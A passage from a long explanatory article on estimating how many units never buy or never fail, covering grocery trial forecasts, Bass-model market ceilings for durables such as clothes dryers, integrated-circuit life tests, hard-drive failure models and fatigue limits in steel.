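Either component can explain why new buyers become rarer, just as either could explain the falling hazard among the Illinois parolees. A model with both has the formula

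F(t) = p · [1 − (α/(α + t))^r],

and the fitting procedure has to divide a single slowdown between p on one side and r and α on the other. Many divisions fit almost equally well.

For Product A, curves with very different ceilings can match the same count. The next table has three that match the count at week 46. The first is the model fitted above, with one rate and a ceiling of 14.4%. The other two let rates vary and also match the count at week 4. One has no ceiling (r = 0.041, α = 1.16 weeks), and the other fixes p at 30% (r = 0.20, α = 1.98 weeks).

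| Week | Actual buyers | One rate, ceiling of 14.4% | Varying rates, no ceiling | Varying rates, ceiling of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78 | 63 | 78 | 78 |
| 13 | 139 | 137 | 128 | 131 |
| 26 | 166 | 174 | 159 | 161 |
| 46 | 185 | 185 | 185 | 185 |
| 52 | 205 | 186 | 191 | 190 |
| 104 | not observed | 187 | 221 | 215 |
| 520 | not observed | 187 | 291 | 263 |

The last two curves are never more than three households apart in the first year, yet one has no never-buyers and the other has 70% of households never buying. If a few households had made their first purchase a week or two earlier, the best estimate of p could have moved a long way between these values. This instability does little damage to the forecast because r and α shift to compensate for changes in p.

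None of the three curves comes close to 205, because none of them uses any information about week 47. The best forecast for week 52 is 207, from the model with one rate and no never-buyers, which was far off at week 13. That is luck, since the late burst of buying happened to match a curve with the wrong shape, and it is a good reason to compare models on many products.

The forecasting contests also do not settle whether some households will never buy. They stop at week 52, so a model is not penalized for treating a household that will buy in year three as one that never will. The disagreement becomes large in the ten-year row of the table, and none of these studies followed a product for ten years.

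The tests support using trial rates that vary across households to forecast the first year, but not adding a separate never-buying share. The success of the exponential-gamma model does not show that every household eventually buys. With the values in the table, it would take roughly 400,000 years for half of all households to try product A.

### Promotions and early estimates

A promotion early in the test can bring purchases forward, and the sudden drop when it ends then looks as if the number of buyers is nearing its ceiling. This is the opposite of what happened to product A in week 47.

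In an invented panel of 1,000 households, all will eventually buy. Each has a hazard of 1% a week, but a coupon raises this to 3% for the first four weeks. After eight weeks about 150 households have bought, 115 of them while the coupon was valid. An analyst unaware of the coupon who fits a model with one rate and a never-buying share estimates that only 181 households will ever buy. In fact about 450 will have bought by the end of the year.

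The usual remedy is to let the promotion multiply each household's hazard. If x measures the promotion in a given week, the hazard in that week is

λ · e^(βx),

where λ is the household's ordinary hazard and β is a number the analyst estimates from the data. In the exponential-gamma formula this amounts to replacing t with a clock that runs faster in some weeks. A week in which the promotion triples the hazard counts as three weeks. The invented panel then has a clock reading of 16 after eight weeks (4 × 3 + 4), and on that clock the hazard is close to constant, so there is no drop left for a ceiling to explain.

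In the 2003 study, this information improved the forecasts mostly when the fitting period was shorter than about 20 weeks. Fader and Hardie later wrote that, with enough data points, promotions have a negligible effect on forecasts of total sales. They leave promotions out of the first version of the spreadsheet model they teach to business students. That version also uses a single rate and a share of households that never buy, because this is the easiest to explain, and the next version lets rates vary. A later version that includes promotions forecast first purchases, repeat purchases and total sales of Kiwi Bubbles to within 10% at the end of the year.

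Analysts can use data on past promotions to correct an early estimate of p, but not to predict the next promotion. For product A, an analyst at week 46 would have needed the company's plans for week 47 and an estimate, from earlier weeks, of how strongly households respond to promotions. The same problem arises when a company moves from a test market to a national launch. Fader and Hardie point out that a forecast that leaves out promotions has to assume that the company and its competitors will repeat their test-market marketing nationally.

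### A ratio taken from earlier launches

Wright and Stern also tried a method that didn't model households. For each past launch, they divided the number of triers at a given week by the number at week 52, and averaged these ratios across launches. To forecast a new product's triers at week 52, they divided its current count by the average ratio for that week.

The ratios depend heavily on the setting. In the test markets, products had on average 60% of their first-year buyers by week 13 and 78% by week 26. In the national launches the figures were 31% and 62%, probably because a product reaches the shops more gradually and the company controls its marketing less closely. Wright and Stern therefore kept separate ratios for each setting. When they tested the method on a product, they left that product out of the average.

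For the national launches, the ratio method's average error at week 52 was 13% with 13 weeks of data, less than half the best model's error. With 26 weeks of data, the ratio method's error was 6% and the best model's was 9%. In the test markets, both had an error of 23% with 13 weeks of data. With 26 weeks, the ratio method's error was 11% and the best model's was 12%.

They then obtained records of 34 more drug launches and applied the ratios from the 12 national launches without changing them. The exponential-gamma model had an advantage because they refitted it to each drug. They also included a straight line as a crude benchmark.

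| Method | Error at week 52, 13 weeks of data | Error at week 52, 26 weeks | Average error over all forecast weeks, 13 weeks of data | Average error over all forecast weeks, 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio from earlier launches | 26% | 13% | 12% | 7% |
| Exponential-gamma model | 28% | 15% | 20% | 12% |
| Straight line | 41% | 25% | 25% | 13% |

The gain at the end of the year is small, and much of the improvement comes in earlier weeks. Still, a method that ignores the shape of the new product's own curve did at least as well as a model built to fit that curve. Thirteen weeks of data on one product contain little information about its later months, less than earlier launches do.

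Product A had 166 buyers at week 26. Dividing that by the average ratio of 0.78 gives a forecast of 213, against an actual total of 205. Product A is one of the 19 launches behind the 0.78, but removing it would barely change the average. The model with one rate and never-buyers, fitted to the same 26 weeks, gave a ceiling of 172. The average ratio allows for late bursts of buying because other products had them, while a curve fitted to product A alone could not allow for a burst that had not happened yet.

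The ratio has no parameter for households that never buy, and it stops at week 52, so it does not estimate the share that will eventually buy. It also works only where there are comparable launches. For a new kind of market, Wright and Stern recommend collecting data on 6 to 12 earlier launches and calculating new ratios from them.

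## Predicted market ceilings for durable goods

The grocery tests ended after a year, but records for durable goods such as televisions and clothes dryers run for decades, so researchers can check old estimates of the eventual number of buyers. Market researchers call that number the ceiling or market potential. The best-known way to estimate it is a model that Frank Bass published in 1969.

### The Bass model

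In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Bass tied the timing of a household's first purchase to the number of previous buyers. Let m be the ceiling and Y the number of households that have bought so far. New buyers then arrive at the rate

(m − Y) · (a + b · Y/m).

The first bracket is the number of eventual buyers who have not bought yet, and the second is their hazard rate. The coefficient of innovation, a, covers purchases prompted by advertising or news reports. The coefficient of imitation, b, sets how much the hazard grows as more people own the product. (Bass called them p and q, but p already stands for the eventual share.)

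Suppose m is 1,000, a is 0.01 and b is 0.4, with time in years. At launch, households buy at a rate of 10 a year. The rate rises to 45 once 100 households have bought and 105 once 500 have, then falls to 37 once 900 have, because few eventual buyers are left. Cumulative purchases follow an S-shaped curve, and sales peak when just under half of the eventual buyers have bought.

Dividing the ceiling m by the total number of households gives p, the share who will eventually buy. In the model, the remaining households never buy. Unlike the grocery and parole models, the Bass model has a hazard that rises over time for eventual buyers, so an analyst may see no slowing in sales for years.

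Bass tested the model on historical data for eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. An analyst in the middle of a launch, however, has data for only the first part of the sales curve.

### Ceilings that rise with the data

When analysts fit the model to a product that is still spreading, the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of buyers already counted. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) refitted the model for twelve innovations as later observations came in. On average, when the observed number of adopters was 10% higher, the estimated ceiling was about 5% higher, b was 10% lower and a was 15% higher, although the model treats all three as constants. If the same relation held while the number of owners doubled, the estimated ceiling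 would rise by about 40%. The estimates of p for the Illinois parolees drifted upwards in the same way.

Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated data from the Bass model with a fixed ceiling to test whether the estimates had risen because the ceilings really were rising, as populations grew or prices fell. The estimates still drifted by about the same amounts. Under conditions typical of marketing data, the estimate of the ceiling m could be 20% too low and the estimate of b 30% too high. The errors depended on how noisy the data were, how many observations there were, and how far the last observation was from the true ceiling.

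They traced the problem to ill-conditioning, meaning the data contain too little information for the number of unknowns. On the rising part of the curve, a low ceiling with strong imitation looks much like a high ceiling with weak imitation, so a little noise can decide which fits better.

A more flexible model does not remove this drift. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters for influences that the Bass model leaves out, and fitted the result to six innovations, the drift got larger. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (Bemmaor and Lee, 2001) tested a version with one extra parameter on twelve series. It fitted past data better on average and forecast slightly better one period ahead, but its average error three periods ahead was about 17% larger than the Bass model's.

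In Bemmaor and Lee's twelve series, the estimated ceiling rose between the first fit and the last in seven and fell in five. They found that the direction depends on the skew of the curve. If late buyers arrive more slowly than the Bass curve allows, each new observation pushes the estimated ceiling up. *The Bass Diffusion Model does not explain diffusion* reports that, for mobile phones in six countries, changing the period by a single year could alter the estimated parameters substantially.

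### How far along the curve must be

A study of solar panels, *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (2019), shows with one line of algebra why the ceiling is so hard to see early on. If imitation drives all purchases, the number of buyers at first grows at the rate b, and the growth rate r then falls as the market fills. Rearranging the model gives

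m = Y · b / (b − r).

If b is 50% a year and growth has slipped to 48%, the ceiling is 25 times the current number of buyers. If growth has slipped to 45%, the ceiling is only 10 times that number, so a small error in measuring growth makes a large difference. Until growth slows, the formula gives no finite ceiling. Later, it can put the ceiling too low. If a recession or a subsidy cut temporarily reduces growth to 5%, the formula puts the ceiling only 11% above the current number of buyers.

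Better statistical methods cannot remove the difficulty entirely. Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, proved a lower limit on the error of any unbiased estimate of the ceiling (one that is right on average), even for an analyst who already knows the strength of imitation. After k purchases, the squared error, as a share of m², is at least of the order of

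m² / k³.

The error is therefore small only once k is well above m^(2/3). For a product with a million eventual buyers, that threshold is about 10,000 purchases, or 1% of the ceiling. Reaching it can still take years, because purchases driven by imitation grow exponentially from a small base. If the number of owners doubles every year at first, it reaches 10,000 after about 13 years, and sales peak after about 20. Baek and colleagues show that in large markets where imitation drives almost all purchases, reaching the threshold takes two-thirds of the time to peak sales. Where more people buy on their own initiative, the wait is shorter.

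Two-thirds of the way to the peak is the earliest that anyone can hope to learn the ceiling. Good estimates come later, because the proof assumes that the Bass model is exactly right and that the only noise is chance in the timing of individual purchases, while real sales also respond to prices, incomes and competitors. Teaching notes titled *Product Adoption and Diffusion* say that in practice forecasters need to see the sales peak itself, and that anyone who has seen it no longer needs the model. That slightly overstates the case, since a company may still want to know how many buyers remain, but it makes its largest decisions about factories and stock before the peak.

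Forecasts made before sales peak can be poor even over a short period. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted the Bass model to early solar installations to predict the following quarters. The Bass predictions were off by 47% on average, compared with 16% for a model of how households weigh buying now against waiting.

### Clothes dryers

Sales had already peaked in one of Bemmaor and Lee's series, for clothes dryers, so an analyst might have expected a sound estimate of the ceiling. They gave the ceiling as a share of the market, presumably US homes. The last column of the table applies the Bass formula to their estimates of a, b and m.

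| Last year of data | Estimated ceiling | Share with a dryer that year, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 22.9% | 19.3% |
| 1961 | 24.1% | 20.8% |
| 1962 | 25.2% | 22.3% |
| 1963 | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| 1964 | 27.8% | 25.2% |

The estimated ceiling rose every year and was always about three percentage points above the share of homes that already had a dryer. By 1963 that share had passed the ceiling estimated in 1960.

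The share of US households with a clothes dryer kept rising for decades. According to the federal table *Households With Selected Appliances and Types of Main Heating Fuel*, 45% had an electric dryer in 1978 and 14% had a gas one, or about 59% in total. By 2005 the total was about 79%. In the 2024 survey by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), 84% of homes had a dryer, nearly four times the ceiling estimated in 1960.

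The low estimate came from the 1956 peak in dryer sales, when the fitted share was about 11%. A Bass curve peaks when just under half of the eventual buyers have bought, so the model put the ceiling at about 23%. The peak was not the midpoint of the market, but this was still not apparent after four more years of data.

The ceiling estimates are also ill-conditioned here. The curves fitted to data up to 1960 and up to 1964 are within about half a percentage point of each other in 1950, 1955 and 1960, but their ceilings differ by five points.

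Statistical bias alone cannot explain an error this large. If the 1960 estimate was 20% too low, the true ceiling would have been about 29%. The rest of the gap arose either because the ceiling rose as incomes and homes changed, or because the Bass curve had the wrong shape for dryers. A fixed m cannot allow for a rising ceiling, since it treats a household that cannot afford a dryer in 1960 as one that will never buy.

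An estimate that falls as data come in can still be too low. For air conditioners, the estimated ceiling dropped from 28.6% with data to 1961 to 22.5% with data to 1964, but in 1978, 33% of households had room units and another 23% had central air conditioning. The estimate for colour television was much closer. It was 95% with data to 1979, and 99% of households had a colour set by 1997. An estimate that high could be at most five percentage points too low.

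### Ceilings set from outside the data

Baek and colleagues found that almost all the difficulty is in estimating the ceiling, while the strength of imitation is easy to learn from early data. An analyst with a ceiling from another source might therefore forecast accurately before the peak. The team used this idea in 2020 to build one of the first COVID-19 forecasts for individual US counties, where the unknown ceiling was the number of people who would eventually have a recorded infection.

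The choice of outside figure then determines how the analyst interprets the data. The 2019 solar study estimated Canada's ceiling at about 3 gigawatts installed, very close to the latest observation and only half of the country's minimum target. When the analysts instead fixed the ceiling slightly above the target, the same slowdown appeared as a strong temporary shock. But a target reflects what a government wants, so it can't be used to tell which interpretation is right.

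A ceiling can also be estimated from a similar product launched earlier. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, call this forecasting by analogy. The analyst fits a model to the older product and assumes that the new one will follow the same pattern. For dryers, the natural comparison is the washing machine, which would have worked well. In 1978, 74% of households had a washing machine and 59% had a dryer, and by 2024 the figures were 85% and 84%. But an analyst in 1960 could also have chosen the separate freezer, another bulky and expensive appliance, which about 35% of households had in 1978 and 37% had in 2024. The early dryer data would not have shown which comparison was better.

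Analysts can also combine the two kinds of evidence with a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible ceilings, often taken from earlier products, and narrows it as sales data arrive. According to *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026), researchers developed these methods because every estimation method is unreliable early in a product's spread. The starting range affects the estimate most during that early period, when the data are weakest.

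The best direct test of analogies comes from Wright and Stern, whose ratios from earlier launches forecast better than fitted models for groceries and drugs. Those forecasts covered the first year of sales, so they are encouraging about the use of similar products but don't test a long-run ceiling. For longer horizons, *Forecasting Methods for Marketing* (Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre, 1987) cites a count of 20 studies that compared econometric models, which link a forecast to causes such as income or price, with other methods. The econometric models were more accurate in 15 studies, equally accurate in three and less accurate in two. These results support using outside evidence, although most of them concern forecasts in general rather than ceilings.

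Goodwin and colleagues conclude that no single method is likely to be accurate for a new durable product. They recommend building the forecast around a formal model and using other methods for the parts the model cannot supply. They also note that forecasters rarely publish a range of possible outcomes with their figures.

In practice, companies mostly rely on managers' judgment, which has a weak record even by the managers' own account. In a 2002 survey that Wright and Stern cite, marketing managers put the accuracy of their new-product forecasts at 58% on average. For products that were new to the world, which have no close analogy, they put it at 40%.

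## Computer chips without defects

The evidence that some homes would never own a clothes dryer came only from the shape of a sales curve. Chip makers also have a physical reason to expect a never-failing group. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, separates manufacturing mistakes that the final test misses from "reliability defects", which show up only as the product ages, so a chip can leave the factory working and fail later.

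Typically, a small proportion of components have a defect that a simple inspection cannot find but that will eventually make them fail. Components without such a defect have virtually no chance of failing under carefully controlled conditions. Meeker (1987) built a model on these facts in *Limited failure population life tests*. It uses the same formula Maltz and McCleary used for parolees, F(t) = p · G(t), but p is now the share of chips that have a defect.

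The physics supports dividing chips into two groups, but it does not give the size of p or the shape of G. Defects also differ in severity, so a chip with a very small flaw may look sound for years. The never-failing group exists only under the conditions of the test, because a sound chip can still burn out in a power surge or wear out after decades.

### The life test of 4,156 circuits

Meeker's example is a life test of 4,156 integrated circuits. The engineers ran them at 80°C and 80% relative humidity, because heat and damp make circuits fail sooner, and stopped after 1,370 hours, or 57 days. By then 28 circuits had failed and 4,128 were still working.

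The engineers wanted to know what share of current production was defective and how long a "burn-in" they needed. In a burn-in, the maker runs every chip before sale so that most of the defective ones fail in the factory. The engineers also hoped that future tests could be much shorter, perhaps 200 or 300 hours.

Most of the failures came early. Seventeen circuits failed in the first 20 hours, and 25 had failed by hour 100. The last three failed at 168, 263 and 593 hours, and none failed in the remaining 777 hours of the test.

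With Weibull timing, the estimate of p is 0.67%, and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.45% to 0.96%. The fitted G(1,370) is 0.999, so the estimate is almost equal to the observed proportion, 28/4,156. The interval is about as wide as chance alone would make it for a count of 28. The choice of timing distribution therefore hardly matters in this test, although it changed many of the estimates for prisoners and shoppers.

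The fitted Weibull has a shape of about 0.5 and a scale of about 28 hours, so half of the defective chips fail within 14 hours and 90% within about 150. A burn-in of 150 hours under the test conditions would cut the defective share from about 7 chips per 1,000 to 7 per 10,000. A shape below 1 means the hazard falls over time even among the defective chips, as it would if some defects were severe and others mild.

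The sample has to be large because p is so small. A standard life test that NASA (2023) describes in a workshop talk runs 45 parts for 1,000 hours at 125°C. If none fails, the test gives 90% confidence that fewer than 5% of the lot are defective, because 45 parts from a lot with 5% defective would all be good only about 10% of the time (0.95^45). But a lot with Meeker's 0.67% defective would pass this test 74% of the time, even if every defective part failed during it. An engineer would need to test about 340 chips from that lot to have a 90% chance of including at least one defective chip.

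### The same test, stopped early

If the engineers had stopped after 100 hours, they would have seen 25 of the 28 failures. The table gives the estimate of p and its interval for three stopping times, all with Weibull timing.

| Test stopped at | Failures | Estimate of p | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 25 | 0.8% | 0.5% to 100% |
| 200 hours | 26 | 0.7% | 0.4% to 1.5% |
| 1,370 hours | 28 | 0.7% | 0.5% to 1.0% |

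At 100 hours the estimate is close to the final one, but its interval extends up to 100%. *Statistical Methods in Reliability*, a training page from the statistical software company JMP, explains that a test has to run long enough to show whether many units are failing slowly or a small fraction are failing rapidly.

The 4,131 chips still working at 100 hours are almost no help with this. Hirose (2000), in *Lifetime Estimation of Defective Products from the Imaginal Mixture*, proved that whenever the estimate of p is below 1, the estimate of the timing distribution G is the same as if only the failed units had been used. Testing more sound chips therefore adds no information about G. The evidence for a plateau is the spacing of the 25 failure times, and very different values of p fit that spacing about equally well.

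| Value of p | Likelihood of the 100-hour data, relative to the best fit | Predicted failures by hour 1,370 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67% | 0.79 | 28 |
| 0.82% (best fit) | 1 | 34 |
| 2% | 0.71 | 52 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 63 |

The 100-hour data are only 1.8 times as likely under the best fit as under a model in which every chip eventually fails (p = 100%). The two curves differ little before hour 100. Between hours 50 and 100, for example, the best fit predicts 4.1 failures and the other model predicts 5.5, while four chips actually failed.

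The actual total at hour 1,370 was 28. An analyst who stopped at hour 100 and used the best fit would have forecast 34, but would have had no good grounds for rejecting a forecast of 63. With the full data, the likelihood of the model with p = 100% is about 20,000 times lower than that of the best fit.

Most of that gain in certainty about the upper limit comes from the second hundred hours, when only one chip failed. The best fit at hour 100 predicts about four failures in that period, and the model with p = 100% predicts seven. The engineers' hope for a 200-hour test was reasonable, at least for this product, because the shorter test would have given nearly the same estimate as the full one, with an upper limit of 1.5% instead of 1.0%. But this result depends on that one quiet stretch. Product A in the grocery tests also had a quiet stretch, of 16 weeks, and then gained 16 buyers in a week.

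The method used to calculate the interval also matters, as Maltz found in his simulations. For the 100-hour data, a symmetrical interval around 0.8% must either include impossible negative shares or stop below 1.7%, which understates the uncertainty. A likelihood interval includes every value of p that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, so it can run from 0.5% to 100%. JMP advises using the likelihood interval when the two differ greatly. The standard textbook *Statistical Methods for Reliability Data* (Meeker, Escobar and Pascual, 2nd ed., 2022) has a section on the limited failure population model that covers likelihood intervals for p.

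### Circuit boards that kept failing

Hirose also describes a case in which more data arrived after the estimate. A manufacturer had shipped about 3,000 electronic boards for communications equipment in 15 lots. By late February 1999, 133 had failed, and the curve of failures seemed to be levelling off.

Hirose fitted the model without knowing of Meeker's work. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had treated this mixture of defective and sound products. He listed the first edition of Meeker and Escobar's textbook among the books that left it out, but that edition has a section on it.

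He estimated that 4.9% of the boards, or 147, were defective, so 14 more would fail. The 95% interval for the total ran from 133 to 173. A model in which every board eventually fails fitted much worse, and a formal test rejected it. By July 2000, another 42 boards had failed, three times the forecast, bringing the total to 175.

The total is just outside the interval but inside a wider one, with an upper limit of 193, that Hirose calculated by letting the timing vary together with p. The model without a never-failing share would have done far worse, predicting more than 500 failures by July 2000 if its times are in days, as the dates suggest.

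So the split was mostly right, but the estimate of p was too low. The fitted timing distribution implied that about 90% of the defective boards' failures would occur before the end of February 1999, but the actual failures continued longer. Hirose does not explain the later failures. Some may have come from defects that took longer to cause a failure than the Weibull curve implied, and some from sound boards that were starting to fail for other reasons.

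### When sound units wear out

Chan and Meeker extended the model to products in which every unit eventually wears out. In their general limited failure population model, a unit is still working at time t if it has escaped both a defect failure and wear-out. Let W(t) be the proportion of units that would have worn out by time t if there were no defects. The share still working is then

1 − F(t) = [1 − p · G(t)] · [1 − W(t)].

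If a share p = 3% of units have a defect and all of those fail within two years, while 10% of the others wear out within five years, then 0.97 × 0.90, or 87.3%, of all units still work after five years. The 97% without the defect will never fail from it, but they will all eventually wear out. The cumulative share of failed units therefore rises quickly, levels off for a while, and then rises again towards 100%.

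Estimating such a model is harder, because a failure in the third year could come from either group. Engineers who fitted it to the lifetimes of circuit boards concluded that they needed to know the cause of at least a few failures to estimate its parameters.

Hard drives are a natural test because they have moving parts and so wear out within their service lives. Backblaze, an American cloud-storage company, has published a daily record of every drive in its data centres since April 2013. Mittman, Lewis-Beck and Meeker applied the extended model to these data, as Amer and Long (2026) describe in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*. The records then ran to early 2016 and covered 75,297 drives of 63 types, each a single manufacturer's product. Mittman and colleagues fitted the model to the 44 types with at least three failures.

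Many types had few failures, so a separate fit for each would have been very uncertain. Mittman and colleagues used a hierarchical model, in which the estimate for each type is based partly on data from the others. They assumed that defective drives have the same distribution of failure times whatever their type, but let the defective share and the wear-out pattern differ by type. They also had to allow for drives already in service when the records began. These drives had survived their early months, so treating them as new would underestimate early failures.

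Lewis-Beck, Tian and Meeker (2020), in *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data*, then checked this model's forecasts against later records. They froze the data at the first quarter of 2016 and forecast failures one week ahead, for 26 weeks, each time removing drives that had failed or left service. For one drive type the model clearly predicted too few failures, possibly because production batches differed. They stopped at 26 weeks because Backblaze had by then retired most drives of many types. Only 28 of the 44 types were still in the data used for prediction. These forecasts test the failure rate over the next few days but not the estimated defective share, because a model in which every drive is defective could give the same weekly rate.

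### Hard drives with and without a defective share

Amer and Long compared the two kinds of model directly on a much larger set of records, covering 504,624 drives of 99 types observed up to June 2026, with 31,881 failures. In the alternative to the defect model, every drive is subject to two Weibull hazards, an early one that falls over time and a later one that rises, so no group is safe from early failure.

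In the defect model, the estimated p is 3.3% for a drive of reference risk. Most drives are safer than that, and the fleet average is 1.24%. Amer and Long warn that this figure is the weight of the early part of a fitted curve, not a count of defective drives, because the data don't show which drives are defective.

On all the data, the defect model fits slightly better than its rival, with a log-likelihood 2.3 higher for one extra parameter. Amer and Long then fitted both models to the records up to the end of a year, forecast the next year's failures, and repeated this for nine years. A forecast scored higher the more probability it had given to the number of failures that occurred. The defect model finished 27 points behind, with a standard error of 24, so chance could explain the gap. When they scored only each model's single best forecast, ignoring its range of uncertainty, the defect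 model did slightly worse in eight of the nine years.

The two models differ only in the early hazard, which falls to zero in the defect model once the defective drives are gone but continues at a low level in the rival. That difference would be visible in a chip test, where hardly anything else fails, but wear-out hides it in hard drives. With the fitted values, a drive of average risk has about a 1% chance of carrying a defect and about an 8% chance of wearing out within five years, so the few late defect failures are hard to detect among the wear-out failures. Backblaze's records can't separate the two kinds of failure either, because they show that a drive failed, or that staff removed it because failure seemed likely, but not the cause.

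Earlier field studies also found that defects mattered less in drive failures than textbooks suggest. Schroeder and Gibson studied about 100,000 drives and found that replacement rates rose steadily with age and that early wear-out mattered more than early defects.

Differences between drive types matter far more for forecasting than the choice between these models. Letting risk vary by type, and using facts about each type such as its maker and capacity, improved the score for single best forecasts by 2,569 points. Replacing a single Weibull with two gained less than a quarter of that, and the defect model and its rival differed by 80 points. In the grocery forecasts, too, letting rates vary helped much more than allowing for a share who never buy.

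The choice of model matters for long-run forecasts, where data are scarce. Only 2% of the recorded operating time comes from drives more than eight years old. Models that give similar forecasts for three years ahead differ by up to 18 percentage points in the predicted share of drives that survive for fifteen years.

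## Metal parts thought to last for ever

Design codes have long treated many steel parts as if they would never wear out. A metal part can break under a small load repeated many times, a process called fatigue. Engineers believed that steel had a fatigue limit, a stress below which it would survive any number of repetitions. If so, all parts kept below that stress belong to the group that never fails.

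### From fatigue test to fatigue limit

In a fatigue test, a machine stretches and compresses a small specimen, or bends it back and forth, and counts the cycles until it breaks. Engineers test specimens at several stresses, measured in megapascals (MPa), and plot the stress against the number of cycles to fracture. This S–N curve slopes downwards because specimens last longer at lower stresses. A specimen that is still whole when the test ends is called a "runout". It is a censored unit whose waiting time is measured in cycles instead of months.

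*Gigacycle fatigue in high strength steels* (Furuya, Hirukawa and Takeuchi, 2019) reports that ordinary steels have clear fatigue limits at about half their tensile strength, the stress that breaks them in a single pull. Their S–N curves, which plot stress against cycles to failure, flatten before ten million cycles, so engineers usually stopped testing there and assumed the curves stayed flat.

At 100 cycles a second, a test of ten million cycles takes 28 hours and a test of a billion takes almost four months. But a crankshaft or a spring may go through as many as ten billion cycles in service (Sonsino, 2007, *Course of SN-curves especially in the high-cycle fatigue regime*), a thousand times as many as in the usual test of ten million.

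### Fractures that start inside the metal

*Titanium Alloy Materials with Very High Cycle Fatigue*, a 2024 review, traces the earliest reports of later failures to 1983. Naito and colleagues at the Japanese company Komatsu published a stepped S–N curve, with no traditional fatigue limit, for a surface-hardened steel. At about the same time, Atrens and colleagues in Switzerland found a second step, after a billion cycles, in the curve for Ti-6Al-4V, a titanium alloy common in aircraft.

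Ultrasonic machines have since made such tests much easier. They vibrate a specimen at its natural frequency, about 20,000 cycles a second, and complete a billion cycles in a day.

The late failures are typical of steels with a tensile strength above about 1,200 MPa. At short lives, cracks in these steels start at the surface. Beyond ten million cycles they mostly start inside, at inclusions (tiny particles of other material such as oxides). Furuya and colleagues describe this with two S–N curves, one for surface cracks, which flattens, and one for internal cracks, which keeps falling. Below a stress close to the old fatigue limit, failures follow the internal curve.

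Deng, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Very High Cycle Fatigue Failure Analysis and Life Prediction*, found no flat stretch in the stress-life curve of a gear steel, which could withstand a billion cycles only at a stress of about 485 MPa. Fitzka, Schönbauer and colleagues (2021), in *Usability of Ultrasonic Frequency Testing*, cite failures of high-strength steel after more than 20 billion cycles.

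These cracks grow very slowly. A crack that grew by one atomic spacing per cycle would be several hundred millimetres long after a billion cycles, much longer than the specimen is wide. Some researchers concluded that most of a specimen's life passes before any crack exists. To check this, Furuya varied the load at set intervals, which leaves visible marks on the fracture surface. Young internal cracks were lopsided and grew, on average, by much less than one atomic spacing per cycle. Furuya and colleagues concluded that slow growth takes up most of the life, although the marks were too coarse to show when a crack began. If they are right, engineers can predict the life of a part from the size of its inclusions.

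Larger specimens break sooner because they are more likely to contain a large inclusion. Fitzka and colleagues describe tests on sheets of a very strong steel in two sizes, one with 76 times the stressed volume of the other. The large specimens lasted about a tenth as long, and their inclusions averaged 9.9 micrometres, compared with 4.4 in the small ones. Suppose that 1% of small specimens contain an inclusion big enough to break them. About 53% of specimens 76 times as large will then contain one, so the share of laboratory specimens that never break does not apply to a crankshaft.

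### Bathias's claim and the replies to it

The French researcher Claude Bathias rejected the fatigue limit. In *There is no infinite fatigue life in metallic materials*, Bathias (1999) studied several aerospace alloys with machines that could reach ten billion cycles in less than a week. Bathias (2000) reported that strength drops by about 10% for steels and 30% for aluminium and nickel alloys between a million and a billion cycles. In *A tribute to Claude Bathias*, Mughrabi and Antolovich (2016) credit him with experimental proof that no limit exists at very long lives.

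Sonsino called the limit a "common prejudice" in design codes and measured the slope of the curve for ten materials at high cycle counts. The last column of the table extends some of those slopes over a thousandfold increase in cycles.

| Material | Strength lost per tenfold increase in cycles | Strength left after a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Cast iron for hubs | 2% | 94% |
| Ball-bearing steel | 3% | 91% |
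| Crankshaft steel | 4% | 88% |
| Spring steel | 8% | 79% |
| Aircraft aluminium alloys | 15% | 61% |

Sonsino regarded the 15% as unusually large, since ordinary machines had given less than 10% for aluminium.

A slope of a few per cent is easy to mistake for a flat line. Suppose a steel loses 5% of its strength with each tenfold increase in load cycles and lasts ten million cycles at 400 MPa. It would last 100 million cycles at 380 MPa and ten billion at about 343 MPa. An engineer who had tested only to ten million cycles would expect a part at 380 MPa to last for ever. Sonsino recommended that designers replace the flat line with a decline of 5% per tenfold increase in cycles for steel and 10% for aluminium, and reported that the international recommendations for welded parts had already changed.

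Bathias's claim still goes further than the evidence. Some alloys fracture late, but that does not prove that every metal eventually breaks. Nor could any test prove that a metal lasts for ever, because every test has to stop after a finite number of cycles, and a trillion cycles would take 19 months even at 20,000 a second.

Some materials do seem to have a fatigue limit. *Bending Fatigue Behavior of 316L Stainless Steel* reports hardly any fractures between a million and a billion cycles and puts the limit at 320 MPa. Fitzka and colleagues note that in some cast aluminium alloys, cracks start at casting pores but then stop growing, even in very long tests. These stopped cracks are better evidence of a limit than a flat curve alone, because they give a physical reason why the specimen survives.

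The limit can also depend on how the part is made. In *Mean‐stress sensitivity of an ultrahigh‐strength steel*, smooth specimens mostly broke from the inside at long lives, but specimens with small drilled holes had a clear limit, probably because the holes lowered the strength so far that, at the limit, the stress on the inclusions was too low to cause failure. Sonsino also accepts a limit where there are no harmful internal defects and no aggressive surface conditions. *Generalization of the Weibull probabilistic compatible model to assess fatigue data* (Fernández Canteli, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Paolino and colleagues that found several limits in one material, one for each cause of failure. On that view, Bathias was right about the old limit but wrong to conclude that no limit exists.

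### Whether fast tests distort the result

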